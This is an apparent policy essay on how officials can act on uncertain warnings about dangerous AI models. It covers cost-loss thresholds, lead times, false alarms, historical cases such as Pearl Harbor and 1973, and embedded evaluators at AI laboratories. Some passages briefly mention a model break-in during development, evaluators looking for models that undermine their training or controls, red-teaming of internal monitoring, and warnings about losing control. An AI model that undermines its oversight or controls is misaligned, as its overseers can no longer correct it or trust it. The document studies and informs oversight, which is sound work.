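| Delay the model's release by three months | $6 billion | 40% | 30% |
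| Ban the model worldwide for a year | $20 billion | 80% | 50% |

If the chance of an attack is 11%, the official should take the first two steps, the updates and backups, but not the delay or the ban. The first two steps also weaken the case for a ban. If each step averts its share of whatever loss remains, the updates and backups together cut the loss from $50 billion to $22.5 billion. The delay is then worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 67%. The ban would avert at most $18 billion, so it wouldn't be worth its $20 billion cost even if an attack were certain.

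Reversible steps cost less because officials can stop them when better evidence arrives. At the rate in the table, delaying a release for two weeks while an outside tester repeats the laboratory's test would cost about $0.9 billion. Publishing a freely downloadable model is much harder to reverse. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that attackers can remove its safeguards, and that policymakers may be unable to fix the problem after its release.

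The rule is less helpful for the largest dangers, because the answer depends heavily on e. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, assuming it can be priced at all, and a pause by American companies alone would cost $500 billion. If the pause averted 10% of the expected loss, it would be worthwhile when p was above 5%. If it averted only 0.1%, because Chinese companies carried on, it wouldn't be worthwhile even if the catastrophe were certain. People who oppose a unilateral pause for this reason disagree with its supporters about e rather than p.

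### How lead time changes the choice

Waiting for better evidence does no harm while there is still time to act on it. In the laboratory's revised memo to the health ministry, hospitals have ten weeks to do eight weeks of work, so the official can spend two weeks checking the warning. After that, the precaution achieves less with each week of delay. If hospitals have time to do only a fifth of the work, protecting backups averts 10% of the loss instead of 50%, and the threshold for acting rises from 8% to 40%. An official whose estimate climbs from 11% to 35% during the delay would have been right to act at the start, but the higher estimate no longer justifies the precaution because it is below the new threshold.

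*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) discusses the "diminishing returns" of warning: the later a warning arrives, the less time is left to act on it. The last messages about a Japanese attack reached Pearl Harbor on the morning it happened, when it may have been too late for effective military action.

Software makers can often repair a flaw quickly. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' head start might have been enough for defenders against Mythos. Vaccines, protective equipment and more resilient infrastructure take much longer. If a vaccine plant takes three years to build and forecasters expect a dangerous biological model in two, the plant will open a year late even if construction starts as soon as the forecast is made.

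Officials therefore have to start preparing for engineered diseases on weaker evidence than they would need for a software flaw. They can begin by screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for new pathogens and stockpiling equipment, all of which Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest. Much of this would also help in a natural epidemic, so part of the money would be worth spending even if AI never helped anyone make a virus.

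### Why waiting for an unmistakable warning fails

Copple (2024), in the US Army War College article *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues that calling a warning unambiguous is always a subjective judgement, and that planners go wrong when they treat it as certainty. Many planners expect a clear sign to arrive while there is still time to act. The article describes a meeting at which American officers tried to define such a sign and were no closer to agreeing after more than 90 minutes.

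In 1973 Israel planned on having 48 hours of clear warning before an Egyptian attack, enough time to call up its reserves. Israeli intelligence also relied on "the Concept", an informal checklist according to which Egypt wouldn't go to war without long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles. Its analysts therefore concentrated on Egypt's air force. But Egypt planned to send ground troops across the Suez Canal without first bombing Israeli airfields. Egypt had held yearly exercises near the canal so that troops there would look routine, and two days before the attack it sent some reservists home. Israel began a partial call-up only on the morning of the attack.

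American commanders in Hawaii had a formal war warning dated 27 November 1941. Eleven months earlier, an admiral there had told Navy leaders that Japan would probably start a war with an air strike on Pearl Harbor. About an hour before the attack, radar operators reported approaching aircraft, and the officer on duty told them to disregard what he took to be American bombers. Copple concludes that the commanders could have acted on the information they had but waited for something clearer.

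She recommends that military plans rely on ambiguous warnings instead. Her two main cases support this, but both were surprises, so they leave out cases in which similar signs led to nothing. She also gives a case in which the signs did become clear in time. American and British intelligence warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine three months ahead, and Russian field hospitals near the border confirmed the danger days before the invasion began.

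With AI, there may be no sign of danger that everyone accepts until a disaster happens. A fixed checklist could also mislead officials, as the Concept misled Israel. An official who calls a model dangerous only if it can break into fully protected networks might overlook one that is very good at tricking hospital staff into revealing their passwords.

### The harm that false alarms do

Officials who follow the cost-loss rule will usually find that their precautions were unnecessary. Suppose they receive 100 warnings about different dangers, each with an 11% chance of being right, and spend $2 billion on each to halve a $50 billion loss. They spend $200 billion and avert about $275 billion in losses, for a net saving of about $75 billion. But about 89 of the 100 precautions will have been unnecessary, and the public may remember those better than the ones that were needed.

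False alarms may also make people less willing to act on the next warning, though the evidence for this is mixed. An official can add this damage to the rule as a cost k that arises only when the danger wasn't real. The threshold then becomes

p > (C + k) / (eL + k)

If each false alarm does $1 billion of damage by making later warnings less credible, the probability needed to justify protecting backups rises from 8% to 11.5%. The official whose estimate is 11% should then look for a cheaper step.

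Frequent alarms can also lead governments to rule by emergency order. Leicht and Phillips-Robins doubt that an arbitrary process, with unknown standards and contested legal authority, would make anyone reliably safer. Hurried decisions are more likely to rest on weak evidence. Officials can also act only on the dangers they hear about, so a company that reports a danger honestly may face restrictions that a more secretive rival avoids.

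A strong response can also provoke the other side. Ikani mentions that Israeli leaders hesitated to mobilise in 1973 partly because mobilising would hurt the economy and might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. A sudden American ban might persuade a rival government that the model was worth copying. These risks are good reasons to keep restrictions narrow and short, but they hardly justify delaying software updates.

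### Four ways to organise a response

Companies and governments have tried or proposed several ways to act on incomplete evidence. The table asks the same questions of each.

| | Actions agreed in advance | Evaluators inside laboratories | Government testing before release | A weekly council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the evidence? | The company, unless it agrees to share | Evaluators, within negotiated limits | Government testers, for models they receive | Laboratories and security officials |
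| Who can check it? | Nobody outside, unless the plan requires it | The evaluators | The testers | Testers, if the White House orders more tests |
| Who must respond? | Whoever the plan names | Nobody outside the company | Nobody, under a voluntary system | One White House official |
| What stops false alarms? | Thresholds that people set in calmer times | Evidence from inside the company | An independent test | A written case for and against |
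| In place by December 2026? | At companies, as their own policies | Early programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes, but voluntary in the United States | No |

Actions agreed in advance might have prevented the abrupt ban of June 2026. Several laboratories already have policies of this kind, and METR tracks their shared features in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, last updated in December 2025. But each company writes its own policy and can rewrite it. American agencies seem to have no public equivalent that commits them to particular steps at particular thresholds.

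A government plan could limit the damage from false alarms by making every restriction expire unless a new test supports it. If a year-long ban costs $20 billion, one that lapses after 30 days costs about $1.6 billion. The plan should also name the tester in advance, because officials choosing during an emergency may be tempted to pick someone who agrees with them.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

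Outside testers used to see a model mainly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how well a company monitors its models and responds to trouble, and testing the finished model reveals little about either.

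There is some evidence that outsiders with more access find problems. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. In February and March 2026, METR also assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

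Anthropic went further in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

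Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own the company's shares or depend on it financially, but Anthropic still chooses them. Redactions can also matter a lot, as they did in METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

OpenAI announced a more limited programme with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or controls (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

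In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal chat. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which may deter employees who want to give a warning.

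OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and its choice of evaluators but says it doesn't meet Altman's promise. That seems fair, though Apollo did win the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under, so readers can at least judge how far to trust a reassuring report.

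### Government testing and the weekly council

Government testers don't depend on a laboratory for their income, but they need money, staff and models to test. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), put CAISI's annual funding at about $10 million in July, compared with $88 million for Britain's AISI. It also found no US government oversight of what laboratories' internal models could do.

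In early 2026, internal models were about two months ahead of public ones. If time horizons double every four months, an internal model could do tasks about 40% longer than those a public model could do.

In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who ran CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes a council to fill this gap. Every week, technical leaders from the AI labs would meet senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including Chinese ones. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation is, and what to do now if it is true. Their classified assessment would go to one White House official with the power to order more tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

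Easterly bases her proposal on a group she set up at CISA, in which competing companies shared information about cyber threats. She says the group lacked a regular schedule and an official who had to act on its findings. Her proposal adds both and doesn't need a new agency or law.

Its main weakness is false alarms. A group that looks for the most dangerous plausible story every week will often find one. If each meeting had a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the council would have a 93% chance of raising at least one each year. Easterly's requirement to record the evidence against each scenario helps, but the council should also give a probability and wait for an outside test before recommending anything expensive. Without that test, officials would rely largely on evidence the laboratories chose to bring.

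Trump's Super Intelligence Force is the closest thing to this council. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that one of its committees will develop ways for laboratories to give the government "early warnings" of breaches and other problems. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the task force may examine whether to require such reports. But the task force is temporary, and its published plans don't include a weekly assessment with one official responsible for the response.

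### Judging a warning afterwards

A warning that leads people to prevent an attack can look like a false alarm, so a quiet year is weaker evidence against the warning than it may seem. Suppose an official thought there was a 25% chance that a danger was real, and that a real danger would certainly lead to an attack within a year if hospitals took no precautions. If they took none and no attack came, the danger wasn't real. If they took precautions that stop half of such attacks, a quiet year should lower the official's estimate only to 14%, and if the precautions stop 90%, only to 23%.

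Investigators may find these explanations easier to separate with AI than with war. They can run the same model against a copy of a hospital network as it was before the updates. They can also look for attacks that failed, and compare hospitals that took precautions with similar ones that didn't.

Hindsight causes the opposite mistake when disaster does strike. In the summer of 2001, an FBI memo mentioned an "inordinate number" of people of interest at flight schools in Arizona. The memo now looks like an obvious sign of the September 11 attacks, but judging how strong a sign it was at the time would require counting similar memos that led nowhere. Easterly's other examples, including the *Challenger* explosion and the Fukushima nuclear accident, have the same limitation.

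Ikani proposes judging warnings by degree rather than calling each one a success or a failure. Her typology has five grades, from full success to complete failure, and applies them separately to three dimensions:

- Analytical: whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time.
- Process: whether the warning reached the people who could act.
- Political: whether decision-makers took it seriously and considered what to do.

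Officials who consider a warning carefully and reject it on its merits haven't failed on the political dimension. A warning can also succeed without preventing the event. Ikani counts the American warning about Ukraine in 2022 as a success in Washington because it was accurate and the administration accepted it, though Russia still invaded. The same warning failed to convince officials in Paris and Berlin, partly because they remembered the intelligence failure over Iraq. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began.

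By these standards, the Mythos warning was probably a near success analytically, since outsiders confirmed the model's hacking ability. It was a moderate success on process, because CISA heard about the model but couldn't use it, and a moderate success politically, because officials believed the warning but responded erratically. The later warnings about losing control did well on process, because they reached the president, but came closer to a significant failure politically. Nobody can yet grade their analysis. Another reader could reasonably move any of these by a grade, but grading the three areas separately still helps locate the problem.

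### A checklist for an official who receives a warning

1. Write down the date, how likely you thought the danger was before the warning, and how likely you think it is now. You will need this record to judge the decision fairly.
2. Ask what event the sender expects, by when, and what result would show the warning to be wrong.
3. Ask someone outside the company to repeat the most important test, and set a deadline.
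4. Find out how long each precaution takes, then work back from the expected danger to the last useful day to start.
5. Estimate C/(eL) for each step, counting only the loss that earlier steps leave behind. Start every step whose threshold you have passed.
6. Give any restriction an end date, and publish what evidence would extend or lift it.
7. Name the person who must decide what happens next, and send usable instructions to the people who must carry them out.
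8. Set a date to review the warning, and decide now what you will count as evidence that it was right.
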